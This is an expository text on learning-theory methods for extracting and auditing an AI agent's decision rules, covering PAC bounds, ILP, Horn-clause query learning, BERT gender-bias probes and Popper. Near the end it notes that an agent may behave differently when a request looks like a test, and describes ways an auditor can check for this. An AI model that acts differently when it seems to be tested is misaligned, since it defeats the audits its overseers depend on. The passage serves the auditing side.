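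A smaller ε excludes these alternatives but requires more examples. At ε = 0.005, the formula gives 5,730 examples, which rules out the alternative of using rule A alone. The best substitutes for rule B in the earlier table were wrong on only 25 requests in 10,000, so ruling them out takes ε = 0.0025 and 11,460 examples. These figures assume that the space contains the exact rules and that the learner fits every example. A learner that tolerates a few errors may drop a rare rule no matter how many examples it has.

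The guarantee also holds only for the distribution the examples came from. If the shop opens a branch near a university and many of the new customers live in shared houses, rule B will matter more often, and a description without it will have a larger error than the auditor measured.

### From enough examples to a fitting rule set

The derivation assumes that the learner returns a rule set that fits, but doesn't explain how to find one. In learning theory, a learner is efficient if its running time and the number of examples it uses both grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. For example, if the running time grows with the square of the input size, doubling the input multiplies the time by four. If the running time grows exponentially, adding a single item may double it.

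By this standard, the refund auditor's problem is efficiently solvable. With at most four rules of at most three literals each, the number of possible rule sets grows roughly with the twelfth power of the vocabulary size, which is polynomial but steep. Without the limits on rule length and number, even this weak guarantee disappears. Much of the theory is therefore about which other restrictions would keep the search efficient.

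### Determinate literals

One such restriction concerns new variables. A literal is determinate if the values of the variables to its left leave at most one way to fill in its new variables. `customer(R,C)` is determinate because each request comes from one customer, but `same_address(C,D)` is not, because a customer may share an address with several people. The depth of a variable is the number of steps that link it to the head. In rule B, R has depth 0, C has depth 1 and D has depth 2.

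Rules that contain only determinate literals, with a fixed limit on depth, are efficiently learnable one at a time. Cohen (1995), in *Pac-Learning Recursive Logic Programs: Efficient Algorithms*, gave a simple algorithm for this. It starts from a "bottom clause", which contains every literal that the declarations allow up to the chosen depth. With the four predicates `customer`, `late`, `standard` and `flagged`, and a depth of 1, the bottom clause is

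`refuse(R) :- customer(R,C), late(R), standard(C), flagged(C).`

Suppose rule A is the agent's only rule. The bottom clause doesn't cover Ann's refusal, so the algorithm substitutes `r1` for `R`, checks the clause's literals one by one, and deletes any that fail, along with any that depend on a deleted literal. Ann's request was late and her account is standard, but the shop has not flagged her, so the algorithm deletes `flagged(C)`, which leaves rule A. The algorithm deletes at least one literal for each refusal the clause misses, so it needs no more corrections than the bottom clause has literals.

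Cohen assumed that the corrections come from equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a rule and receives either a "yes" or an example that the rule gets wrong. A batch of randomly sampled decisions can replace the query. If one of them contradicts the rule, it is the correction. If a large batch contains no contradiction, the rule's error is probably small.

The algorithm fails on rule B. Suppose Cara lives with Hal as well as Eli, and the shop has flagged only Eli. When the algorithm reaches `same_address(C,D)`, it has to choose a value for D. If it chooses Hal, `flagged(D)` fails, and the algorithm deletes the literal that matters most. Trying both flatmates is easy for one refusal, but 20 refusals with two flatmates each give over a million combinations.

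Rule B nevertheless belongs to another efficiently learnable class, the rules of bounded locality, which Cohen describes in the companion paper, *Pac-learning Recursive Logic Programs: Negative Results*. Two variables that do not appear in the head belong to the same group if they share a literal or if a chain of such variables connects them. The locality of a rule is the largest number of literals that involve any one group. In rule B, C and D form a single group, and all three literals involve it, so the locality is 3. For any fixed limit on locality and on the number of arguments per predicate, single rules without recursion are PAC learnable, whether or not their literals are determinate.

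This works because only polynomially many small groups of literals are possible, and the learner can treat each group as a single test, like an extra column in a table. The computation required rises steeply with the limit. A rule about a flagged customer who shares an address with someone who shares a payment card with the applicant has a locality of 4 and needs many more columns.

### Recursive rules

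A rule is recursive if the predicate in its head also appears in its body. Suppose that another of the shop's agents blocks accounts, and that it blocks a customer if the shop has flagged that customer or if it has blocked the person who referred them:

`blocked(C) :- flagged(C).`

`blocked(C) :- referred_by(C,D), blocked(D).`

These two rules cover chains of referrals of any length, which no fixed number of non-recursive rules can do. The first is called the base rule because it ends the chain. If each customer has at most one referrer, both rules are determinate.

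Cohen worked out how much recursion a learner can handle efficiently. In every row of the table, the depth of the rules is bounded, and the recursive literals introduce no new variables. The rules are determinate in every row except the last.

| What the learner has to find | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One rule without recursion | none | learnable |
| One recursive rule with a fixed number of recursive literals | the base case | learnable |
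| One such recursive rule and its base rule | a "basecase oracle" | learnable |
| One rule with a single recursive literal, and its base rule | none | as hard as learning DNF |
| Two rules with one recursive literal each | the base case | as hard as learning DNF |
| Any number of rules with one recursive literal each | the base case | as hard as breaking certain codes |
| One rule with any number of recursive literals | the base case | as hard as breaking certain codes |
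| One recursive rule of bounded locality | the base case | as hard as breaking certain codes |

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) consists of several "and" conditions joined by "or". Whether a learner can efficiently find such formulas from random examples was a long-standing open problem when Cohen wrote.

The basecase oracle reports whether the base rule alone accounts for a given example. To supply this, the auditor of the blocking agent would have to know whether each customer was blocked because of a flag on their own account or because of a referral, but the agent's decisions don't include reasons. Cohen points out that a short list of candidate base rules can replace the oracle. The auditor can then run the learner once per candidate, which is practical if the base rule is as simple as `flagged(C)`.

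To prove the results in the last three rows, Cohen showed that recursive rules can simulate simple computers. In the row with many rules, each rule encodes one step of a machine with a small memory. The machine accepts from its current state if it accepts from the next one. A learner that could handle all such rule sets could also learn to predict any such machine from examples of its behavior. Earlier work had shown that this would make it possible to break RSA encryption, among other codes. The result still holds if the learner may return any program that makes fast predictions, so changing the notation for the rules would not avoid the problem.

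Working systems had nevertheless learned recursive programs outside the learnable classes. Cohen concluded that these systems must have benefited from special properties of the target programs or the examples. FOIL, for instance, often received every example up to a certain size instead of a random sample. An auditor who can run the agent could produce such a set by testing the agent on every referral chain of up to four people.

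### Conjunctive queries from random examples

The body of rule B is what database researchers call a conjunctive query. It tests whether some C and D make all of its literals true. Ten Cate and colleagues proved that if the length and locality of conjunctive queries aren't limited, no efficient algorithm can PAC learn them from random examples unless RP = NP. That would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for a large family of problems, which is almost certainly false. The result holds even for queries that use only one relation and one property and follow a single chain of objects. It also holds if all the examples come from one database, as they do at the shop.

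The proof links learning to fitting, the problem of deciding whether any query agrees with a given list of labeled examples. If there were an efficient PAC learner, one could give it random draws from a list of k examples and require an error below 1/k. A query that got even one example wrong would have an error of at least 1/k, so a successful learner would have to return a query that fits them all. An efficient learner would therefore solve the fitting problem.

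Fitting, however, is at least as hard as a well-known problem in logic: deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "X₁ is false or X₂ is true". Ten Cate and colleagues translate each list of conditions into a small database. With two variables, the query describes a chain of four steps, standing for "X₁ false", "X₁ true", "X₂ false" and "X₂ true". Requiring the object at a step to have the property, such as a fraud flag, means choosing the value that step stands for.

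The database contains one positive example for each variable, which the query can fit only if it doesn't choose both "true" and "false" for that variable. A single negative example has one branch for each condition. If the query chooses none of the values that would satisfy a condition, it matches that condition's branch and so gets the negative example wrong. A query therefore fits all the examples exactly when its choices satisfy every condition. For the conditions "X₁ is true", "X₂ is true" and "X₁ is false or X₂ is true", a fitting query must have flags at the second and fourth steps.

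Fitting queries can be enormous, and ten Cate and colleagues had to work around this to complete the proof. In one of their constructions, each positive example leads into a loop, and the loops have different prime lengths. A fitting query has to reach a marked object in every loop after the same number of steps, so that number must be a multiple of all the primes. With the first ten primes, the database has 259 objects, but the smallest fitting query has more than six billion variables. The proof avoids such cases by using only tree-shaped databases.

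### The same rules with membership queries

The difficulty disappears if the learner can also make membership queries, which means constructing an example and asking for its label. An auditor could do this by submitting a made-up request and recording the agent's decision. Ten Cate and colleagues proved that conjunctive queries and unions of them, which correspond to sets of rules, are efficiently PAC learnable when the learner has both random examples and membership queries.

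The algorithm starts with a refusal and removes facts from it one at a time. In Cara's case, the auditor submits the same request without the record that she shares a phone number with Eli. The agent still refuses, so that fact was unnecessary. Without the flag on Eli's account, the agent approves, so the auditor puts the flag back. After one pass through the facts, three remain:

`customer(r3,cara), same_address(cara,eli), flagged(eli).`

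Replacing the names with variables gives the body of rule B. If the records hold 30 facts about Cara and the people connected to her, the reduction takes 30 test requests. Ann's refusal reduces to the body of rule A in the same way.

The algorithm then checks whether two refusals have the same explanation. It builds an example containing only what the two reduced cases have in common, which for Ann and Cara is a request from a customer with no other recorded properties. The agent approves this request, so the two refusals need separate rules. If the agent had refused, a single, more general rule would have covered both, and the algorithm would have reduced the combined example too. The final rule set is never larger than the smallest correct one, so the earlier bound for short hypotheses applies.

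The learner still needs the random examples. *Conjunctive Queries* (ten Cate and Dalmau, 2020) showed that membership queries alone cannot identify every conjunctive query exactly, even with unlimited time, because for some queries no finite set of examples rules out all the alternatives. Adding equivalence queries makes exact learning efficient.

Random examples also give the refund auditor a starting point. Someone who invents test requests might never think of a flagged flatmate, but 598 random decisions have a 95% chance of including at least one refusal that only rule B explains. The auditor can set aside the refusals that rule A covers and reduce one of the rest. The whole procedure takes about 600 logged decisions and a few dozen test requests, whereas excluding the substitutes by fit alone takes 11,460 random decisions.

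This comparison assumes an agent that follows rules like A and B exactly. Under those rules, adding a fact to the records can never turn a refusal into an approval, so a single pass through the facts is enough. If the agent had a rule containing `not standard(C)`, adding a fact could reverse its decision, and the proof would no longer apply. The agent must also respond normally to records with missing facts, which it may never have seen in training.

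### What practical solvers can do

Worst-case hardness results like these show that no algorithm is fast for every target, database and distribution, but a particular agent's rules may still be easy to find. Ten Cate and colleagues also note that a polynomial number of random examples is enough if the learner may take longer. The learner can try queries in order of size, and the exponent in its running time then depends on the size of the target. Rule B has three literals, so that exponent is small.

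This strategy is called bounded fitting. The learner looks for a fitting formula of size 1, then size 2, and so on, and stops at the first one it finds. In *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts*, ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023) proved that bounded fitting generalizes in the PAC sense and that several other natural methods do not. Their implementation uses a SAT solver for each step, which is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. SAT solvers are also very slow in the worst case, but decades of engineering have made them fast on many practical problems.

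The theory gives little reason to expect this to work. Funk, Jung and Voellmer (2025) proved in *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* that deciding whether a fitting formula of a given size exists is NP-complete, even with one positive and one negative example. They also examined learners that prefer the most specific fitting formula, the most general one, or the one that follows the fewest relations. With minor exceptions, none of these learners generalizes from a reasonable number of examples. For instance, a learner that avoids following relations may describe each refused customer separately instead of following one more relation to the flagged flatmate they have in common.

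Dropping the preference for short formulas makes fitting easy but gives poor results. Funk and colleagues (2026) describe a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a formula fitting as many training examples as possible. They compared it with bounded fitting on standard benchmarks, with a five-minute limit. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall on unseen examples, and a perfect score is 1.

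| Data set | Best fit: size | Best fit: F1 | Bounded fitting: size | Bounded fitting: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 53,270 | 0.53 | 5 | 0.81 |
| Carcinogenesis | 4,716 | 0.56 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Mammographic | 1,925 | 0.76 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Lymphography | 331 | 0.74 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Pyrimidine | 61 | 0.90 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Premier League | 23 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.97 |

The hepatitis formula with 53,270 symbols had largely memorized its training data and was too long for anyone to read. Size alone doesn't determine how well a formula performs, since a rival tool based on decision trees scored 0.83 on hepatitis with formulas of about 1,400 symbols. The score of 0.73 on carcinogenesis is only slightly better than the 0.71 from labeling every example positive.

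Running times depended heavily on the data and the language. Searching all formulas up to size 8 on the hepatitis data took 37 seconds in the basic language, but two and a half hours when the language also allowed counting, comparing numbers and following relations backward. On the lymphography data, these additions made almost no difference, with every search taking about 19 seconds. Merging individuals that the basic language cannot tell apart reduced the hepatitis data from 6,812 individuals to 9 and the search time to 1.6 seconds. An auditor can't predict such differences from a complexity theorem and has to try the solver on the agent's own records.

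If the solver finishes searching every size up to 8 without finding a formula that fits, no formula of size 8 or less in the chosen vocabulary matches all the recorded decisions. The auditor then has to add predicates, allow longer rules or accept some errors. If the solver runs out of time before finishing the search, a short and exact description may still exist.

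## Learning rules by questioning the model

A learner that can put its own requests to the refund agent needs far fewer decisions than one that only reads the log. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied learners that get all their information by asking questions, mainly the membership and equivalence queries described earlier. When a hypothesis is wrong, an equivalence query returns an input called a counterexample. In exact learning, the learner must end with a hypothesis that agrees with the model on every input, however unhelpful the counterexamples are.

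### The Horn algorithm

*Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses* (Angluin, Frazier and Pitt, 1992) gives the classic algorithm for learning if-then rules this way. A Horn clause is a rule with no negated literals in its body and at most one literal in its head. Rules A and B have this form, and so does a constraint, which has no head. The algorithm handles only yes-or-no properties. It could use "has a flagged flatmate" as a ready-made property, but it couldn't build that property from `same_address` and `flagged`.

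Suppose that another of the shop's agents checks the form that comes with each returned item. The form has four boxes: `electrical`, `opened`, `report` (the customer attached a fault report) and `serial` (the customer gave a serial number). The agent rejects any form that breaks one of two rules:

`electrical ∧ opened → report`

`electrical ∧ report → serial`

Here ∧ means "and", and the arrow means that the boxes on its left require the box on its right. ⊥ means "never", so `a ∧ b → ⊥` forbids a and b from occurring together. The learner knows the boxes but not the rules. It starts with no rules, so it accepts every form. Each row of the table begins with the counterexample the learner receives for its current hypothesis.

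| Boxes ticked in the counterexample | Agent | Membership query | Hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| electrical, opened, report | rejects | none | `electrical ∧ opened ∧ report → ⊥` |
| all four | accepts | none | `electrical ∧ opened ∧ report → serial` |
| electrical, opened, serial | rejects | electrical, opened: rejected | `electrical ∧ opened → report ∧ serial` |
| electrical, report | rejects | electrical: accepted | the same rule, plus `electrical ∧ report → ⊥` |
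| electrical, report, serial | accepts | none | `electrical ∧ opened → report ∧ serial` and `electrical ∧ report → serial` |

The learner can infer from the first rejection that the agent has some rule whose conditions are among the three ticked boxes. The learner doesn't know which of those boxes matter or what is missing, so it adopts the strongest rule that rejects the form. The agent accepts the second form, which has the same three boxes ticked and a serial number, so the learner weakens the rule.

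The central step comes with the third form, when the learner keeps only the boxes that the form shares with the body of its rule, `electrical` and `opened`. It submits a form with just those two ticked. The agent rejects that form too, so the learner moves `report` from the body to the head. When it compares its rule with the fourth form in the same way, only `electrical` is left, and the agent accepts a form with that box alone. The learner therefore starts a second rule, which it weakens after seeing the fifth form. The answer to the next equivalence query is "yes". The first learned rule requires a serial number that the agent's own first rule doesn't mention, but the two rule sets accept exactly the same forms, because the required report itself requires a serial number.

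The learner compares forms because unticking one box at a time can fail. The auditor could remove the facts behind Cara's refusal one at a time because removing a fact never causes the refund agent to refuse, but unticking a box can break a rule. Angluin and colleagues give an example which, translated into forms, has the rules `report → electrical` and `report ∧ opened → serial`. The agent rejects a form with `electrical`, `opened` and `report` ticked because the serial number is missing. If the learner unticks `electrical`, the form also breaks the first rule, so the agent still rejects it after the learner unticks `opened`. The learner is left with `report` alone and finds only the first rule. It can then receive the original form as a counterexample again and repeat these steps forever.

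To learn m rules over n boxes, the algorithm needs at most m(n + 1) rejected and mn accepted counterexamples, and at most m²(n + 1) membership queries. Learning ten rules over 30 boxes therefore takes at most 611 equivalence queries and 3,100 membership queries, although there are more than a billion possible forms. With only one of the two kinds of query, no algorithm can learn every set of Horn rules in polynomial time.

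Arias and Balcázar proved in *Construction and learnability of canonical Horn formulas* (2011) that the algorithm always ends with the same rule set, whichever counterexamples it receives. So if an auditor runs it twice and gets different rules, the model doesn't follow Horn rules, its answers were inconsistent, or at least one run stopped too early.

For relational rules, Arias, Khardon and Maloberti (2007) built LogAn-H, a learner with an interactive mode that uses both kinds of query. Such methods can learn Rule B. However, the known exact algorithms for relational rules can need resources that grow faster than any polynomial in the number of variables, so longer chains of relations soon become hard to learn.

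### Random tests in place of equivalence queries

Answering an equivalence query about a neural network exactly requires a way to cover every input. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes such queries as almost always infeasible to answer, even for systems that readily answer membership queries.

Angluin proposed testing the hypothesis on random inputs instead, which also works for Cohen's algorithm. The first input the hypothesis gets wrong serves as the counterexample, and if the tests find none, the learner stops.

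A bad hypothesis can pass such a test by luck, and every further test is another opportunity for this to happen, so later tests must be longer. As with random samples, a hypothesis with an error above ε passes a test of q inputs with probability at most e^(−εq). To keep this probability below δ/2^i in the i-th test, the learner needs

q_i = (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) / ε

inputs. Since δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … never exceeds δ, the probability that a bad hypothesis passes any of the tests is at most δ.

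At ε = δ = 0.05, the first test takes 74 inputs and the tenth takes 199. The six equivalence queries about return forms would take at most 654 random forms. That is far more than the 16 different forms that exist, because the length of a test doesn't depend on the number of boxes. The formula becomes wasteful if the learner needs many tests, since 611 of them take about 2.6 million inputs. An auditor who knows the maximum number of tests in advance can instead give each one an equal share of δ, which takes 189 inputs per test and about 115,000 in total.

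The learner is no longer guaranteed exact agreement, only a PAC guarantee holds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final rules have a fidelity of at least 1 − ε on the distribution that supplied the test inputs. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that other exact learning results carry over to PAC learning with membership queries in the same way.

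One of Angluin's examples shows how much weaker the PAC guarantee is. Suppose a model behaves unusually on a single 30-bit code, and the learner knows only that such a code exists. Exact learning can take over a billion queries, because each query may eliminate only one code. The number of samples a PAC learner needs grows only linearly with the length of the code. But if the special code never comes up in those samples, the learner can name any code it hasn't seen and still be right about nearly all inputs, which wouldn't help an auditor looking for a secret trigger.

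The choice of distribution also affects what the learner finds. Only 0.5% of the refund agent's logged requests depend on rule B alone, so a first test of 74 logged requests has a 69% chance of containing none of them. If separate coin tosses decide whether each test request is late, comes from a standard account and involves a flagged flatmate, 37.5% of the test requests depend on rule B alone, and the test will almost certainly reveal when the hypothesis lacks that rule. But high fidelity on coin-toss requests doesn't guarantee high fidelity on real ones. An auditor can require the hypothesis to pass both kinds of test, splitting δ between them.

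### Models that do not follow Horn rules

Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, adapted the Horn algorithm to neural networks and faced three obstacles. First, the algorithm needs equivalence queries, which they replaced with random tests. Second, language models read sentences, whereas the algorithm works with lists of true and false values. Third, a neural network is very unlikely to follow a set of Horn rules exactly, and if it doesn't, the original algorithm may never stop.

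The refund agent runs into the third obstacle if the auditor describes each case by four properties: `late`, `standard`, `flatmate` (the customer has a flagged flatmate) and `refuse`. An example now includes the decision, and a membership query asks whether the agent really makes that decision in that situation. The agent obeys two Horn rules:

`late ∧ standard → refuse`

`flatmate → refuse`

It also refuses only when one of these reasons applies. For late requests, this means `late ∧ refuse → standard ∨ flatmate`, where ∨ means "or". This isn't a Horn rule, because a Horn rule can't have an "or" in its head.

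Suppose the learner's counterexample is a refusal of a late request from a premium customer with no flagged flatmate, which the agent would have approved. The learner can exclude this case by requiring every refused late request to come from a standard account, until the agent refuses one from a premium customer with a flagged flatmate. It can then require a flagged flatmate instead, until the agent refuses a late request from a standard customer without one. The learner then has no rule left to exclude the original counterexample, which can come back.

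The adapted learner detects when no Horn rule can exclude a false case without also excluding a genuine one. This happens when the properties that several genuine cases share are exactly the properties of the false case. The learner then puts the false case on a separate list of exceptions and continues. At the end it returns the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that the model's behavior implies.

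For the refund agent, the envelope is the two Horn rules above. The agent always obeys both, but so would an agent that refused everybody. The agent produces eight of the 16 combinations of the four properties. The envelope allows 11, and the extra three are refusals without a reason. In general, an envelope learned exactly contains only true rules, because the model's behavior implies each of them, but it omits everything that Horn rules cannot express.

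The closed-world assumption happens to fill this gap for the refund agent, since a request then counts as approved unless the rules entail a refusal. It wouldn't help with an agent that refuses late requests from customers without standard accounts. As a Horn-style rule, that policy becomes `late → standard ∨ refuse`, which the envelope drops. No remaining rule would entail a refusal, so the description would predict that the agent approves everything.

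The auditor can reduce the loss by adding properties that stand for negations, such as `premium` for customers who are not standard. Blum and colleagues do this for every property in one of their proofs and show that the envelope then loses nothing. The same proof shows that learning envelopes efficiently is at least as hard as learning arbitrary logical formulas efficiently, which nobody knows how to do.

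The learner always stops, but in the worst case it takes exponential time. The bound on its running time depends on how many combinations the envelope allows but the model never produces. The refund agent has three such combinations, and the number doubles with each irrelevant property the auditor adds, so 20 irrelevant properties raise it to more than three million. If the number grows only polynomially, so does the running time.

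### Occupation and gender in BERT models

Blum and colleagues tried the method on the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from the late 2010s that learned by filling in missing words. Each assignment of truth values described a person using 26 variables: five for birth period, nine for place, ten for occupation and two for gender. At most one variable in each group could be true.

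A lookup table turned the first three groups into a sentence with a blank at the start, for example "… was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer." If a group had no true variable, the sentence listed that detail as unknown. The model then filled the blank with a pronoun, and the membership query returned "yes" if the pronoun matched the gender in the assignment. For a male nurse from Europe, born between 1892 and 1934, a RoBERTa model gave "she" a probability of 0.79 and "he" 0.07, so the query returned "no." A rule such as `nurse ∧ male → ⊥` therefore means that the model never chooses "he" for a nurse.

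The researchers ran the learner ten times on each model, with a limit of 50, 100 or 200 simulated equivalence queries. They counted a rule as reliable if it appeared in at least seven runs. The table shows how many runs produced each rule with a limit of 100, and a dash means fewer than seven.

| The model never chooses | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
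| "he" for a nurse | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "she" for a mathematician | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "she" for a banker | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| "she" for a footballer | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| "she" for a priest | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "she" for a diplomat | 10 | 10 | 10 | – |
| "she" for a lawyer | 9 | – | 8 | 10 |
| "he" for a dancer | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| "he" for a singer | – | 10 | – | – |
| "he" for a fashion designer | – | – | – | 10 |

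With a limit of 200, the first five rules appeared in every run on every model. They also agreed with a simpler probe, in which the researchers compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" directly.

Stopping early can leave false rules in the result, because the learner starts with the strongest possible rule and weakens it only when it finds a counterexample. This may have happened with RoBERTa-large. With a limit of 100, seven runs produced `singer ∧ male → before 1875`, meaning the model chooses "he" for a singer only if the singer was born before 1875. With a limit of 200, this rule fell below the threshold, and eight runs produced a narrower one that excludes "he" only for singers born between 1951 and 1970.

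The limit also means that the rules have no PAC guarantee, as Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*. They repeated the case study with eight occupations, but had the models label random sentences and then fitted decision trees to the labels. With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and no errors allowed on the sample, their formula gave a sample size of 124 sentences for a tree with three questions and 321 for one with 18. The most frequent rule again linked nurses with "she". But ε = 0.2 corresponds to a fidelity of only 80%. If refusals were rare enough, a description of the refund agent could reach that while missing both of the agent's rules.

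Neither study needed a sophisticated learner to find these biases. The template in the first allows 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 sentences, counting the unknown values, and the one in the second allows 360. Ozaki and colleagues collected their labels in 85 to 510 seconds, whereas a run of the Horn learner with a limit of 200 took 12 to 16 hours. Asking the model about every sentence would have been faster and left no uncertainty about that template. Queries should have an advantage with larger vocabularies, where nobody can try every combination, but these experiments didn't test that.

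### Newer models and agents

Few researchers appear to have applied query learning to the language models and agents of 2025 and 2026. Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues came closest in *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models* (2025), but the four open models they used, with 7 to 47 billion parameters, were already well behind the best models of the time. The researchers extracted ontologies, which are sets of statements about how concepts relate, such as that conifers are gymnosperms that bear cones. The learner received only the vocabulary and asked questions like "Can algae be considered a subcategory of plant?" Random samples of statements replaced the equivalence queries. For an animal ontology with 21 terms, a sample contained 542 statements, again with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1.

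The researchers used the F1 score to compare each learned ontology with one written by human experts. The average score over all models and prompts was 0.48 for football and for family relations, 0.43 for animals and 0.28 for types of cell. The best result on animals was 0.78, for Mixtral with natural-language questions. On nine sets of medical terms, Mistral scored between 0.25 and 0.43, and a tenth set exhausted the computer's memory. When a program that knew the target ontology answered the questions instead of the language model, the scores rose to between 0.89 and 1, so the main problem was the models' answers rather than the learning algorithm.

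These scores measure how well the learned ontology agrees with the experts, not how well it describes the model. Mistral's answers, for example, wrongly implied that all carnivores are mammals. An ontology that includes this mistake describes the model better but scores worse. To check how well the learned rules describe a model, an auditor would have to compare them with new answers from that model.

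For agents that act in several steps, a finite automaton, which consists of states and the transitions between them, is often a better description than a list of rules. Angluin's L\* is a well-known algorithm for learning such automata exactly. *Learning Tree Automata with Term Rewriting* (2026) extends L\* to tree-shaped inputs and gives the learner advance knowledge from which it can infer some answers. This reduces the number of queries, which matters if a language model supplies the answers, because each equivalence query then takes many membership queries.

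Recent work on AI agents, however, learns automata from recorded runs. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to sort an agent's actions and observations into abstract categories, then learns an automaton from the runs. Its main example is penetration testing, in which an agent attacks a computer system to find its weaknesses. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact automata from eight datasets of runs within milliseconds, and uses them to predict an agent's next step and detect likely failures early.

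Neither method requires running the agent again. But a recording contains only the steps that the agent took, so if a step is missing, the auditor can't tell whether the agent would never take it or just had no occasion to. A membership query could settle this if the auditor can put the agent into the relevant state.

### Answers that mislead the learner

Language models may give different answers to the same question, and the Horn algorithm has no protection against this. Suppose the form-checking agent had just once rejected the form with only `electrical` ticked. The learner would have shortened its correct rule about opened items to `electrical → opened ∧ report ∧ serial`. When the agent later accepted the same form, the learner would have had to delete everything in the rule's head, losing the rule.

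Repeating each question helps if the errors are independent. If the agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time, 3,100 membership queries produce about 310 wrong answers. Asking each question 17 times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance that any of the 3,100 results is wrong to below 4%, but requires 52,700 queries. Repetition doesn't help where the agent is almost evenly split, because no yes-or-no rule describes its behavior there. In those cases, the auditor needs a learner that can score inconsistent answers.

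Magnini and colleagues stored the model's first answer to each question and reused it. They also counted a statement as true whenever it followed from others that the model had labeled true, even if the model labeled it false. Both measures keep the learner from getting stuck, but they make the model look more consistent than it is. An auditor who uses them should report how often these measures changed an answer.

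A model may also decline to answer. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* shows that efficient learning is still possible when the teacher leaves a constant fraction of membership queries unanswered. The result covers rules without negation, which includes the refund agent's rules once `flatmate` is a property. But it assumes that the unanswered queries are random. A language model is more likely to decline on particular subjects, and the learned rules would then be weakest there.

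Question wording had a large effect in the ontology experiments. The table shows averages over the four models and the five small ontologies. The formal notation was one ontology engineers use, and the guidelines included an instruction to answer "False" when unsure.

| Form of the question | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal notation | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Formal notation with guidelines | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
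| Natural language | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Natural language with guidelines | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The guidelines made the models more cautious, sometimes too cautious. Mixtral's score on animals fell from 0.78 to 0.37, and on cells it affirmed so few statements that the learner returned an empty ontology. Some models also tended to answer "True" to any long question. Splitting long questions into short ones and removing redundant terms raised Mistral's score on natural-language questions from about 0.5 to about 0.7.

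Rules learned this way describe a model together with a particular prompt. The auditor of the refund agent should therefore keep the shop's instructions and vary only the customer's message. A rule that holds across several paraphrases of that message is more likely to hold for real customers.

A learner can also ask about situations that never occur. Angluin noted that an expert might be able to classify X-rays of possible tumors, but a learner would have difficulty producing artificial X-rays with exactly the features it wanted to ask about. The difficulty is less obvious with database records. To find out whether Ann's and Cara's refusals had the same explanation, the auditor submitted a request from a customer with no other recorded properties. A real customer always has an account type, so the agent might refuse this request because the record looks damaged. The learner would then merge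 the two explanations into one rule, that the agent refuses everybody. Filling the gaps with ordinary values, such as a premium account and an address that nobody else shares, makes the request realistic without adding either reason for refusal.

Finally, an agent may behave differently when a request looks like a test, and a long series of nearly identical requests looks like one. More queries won't correct this, since the PAC guarantee covers only the behavior that the tests elicit. The auditor can check for this by resubmitting logged requests in the test environment and comparing the decisions with the original ones. If the decisions match on 598 randomly chosen requests, the auditor can be 95% confident that the two settings differ on less than 0.5% of requests. But this check covers only ordinary requests, and the constructed ones are more likely to look like tests. To check those,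 the auditor would have to mix a few into the agent's normal work and compare the decisions with those from the test environment.

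## Searching for rules when some examples do not fit

A single wrong answer can make the Horn algorithm delete a correct rule. Many ILP systems avoid this by searching for the rule set that scores best over a batch of recorded decisions, even if it gets some of them wrong. The score penalizes both errors and extra rules, and their relative weights determine how many errors a rule must prevent to be worth adding. Under one common weighting, adding the refund agent's rule B doesn't improve the score until the auditor has collected a thousand decisions or more.

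### Popper's loop

*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) describes how Popper, the system whose declarations the refund auditor uses, finds its rules. Popper repeatedly generates a rule set that the declarations allow, tests it on the examples, and, if it fails, adds constraints that exclude other rule sets bound to fail for the same reason. The system is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that science advances by refuting conjectures.

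A rule set can fail in two ways, sometimes both at once. It is too general if it entails a refusal for a request that the agent approved. Adding rules or removing conditions can't fix this, so Popper excludes every generalization of the rule set. It is too specific if it doesn't entail a refusal that the agent made. Adding conditions can't fix this, so Popper excludes every specialization.

Popper starts with the smallest rule sets and moves on to larger ones when it has none of the current size left to try. The table shows some of the steps for the auditor's first five requests.

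| Proposal | Wrongly refuses | Misses | What Popper excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refuse(R) :- late(R).` | Ben | Cara | sets that contain this rule, and sets made up only of longer versions of it |
| `refuse(R) :- customer(R,C).` | Ben, Dev, Gus | nobody | sets that contain this rule |
| `refuse(R) :- customer(R,C), flagged(C).` | nobody | Ann, Cara | sets that contain this rule or a longer version of it |
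| `refuse(R) :- customer(R,C), same_address(C,D).` | Dev | Ann | sets that contain this rule, and sets made up only of longer versions of it |
| Rules A and B | nobody | nobody | nothing, because the search is over |

Rule A is a longer version of the first proposal, so Popper never tests it alone, because if refusing all late requests misses Cara, refusing only some of them will too. Popper can still combine rule A with rule B, which is not a version of that proposal. The second proposal refuses everyone. Its longer versions include both rule A and rule B, and Popper keeps them because extra conditions might remove the three mistakes. The third proposal explains no refusals, so neither it nor any longer version can be part of a smallest rule set.

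No rule set with fewer than eight literals, counting the heads, fits all five requests. Popper therefore works through the smaller sizes before it reaches rules A and B. When the examples contain no errors, it always returns a smallest rule set that fits, if one exists.

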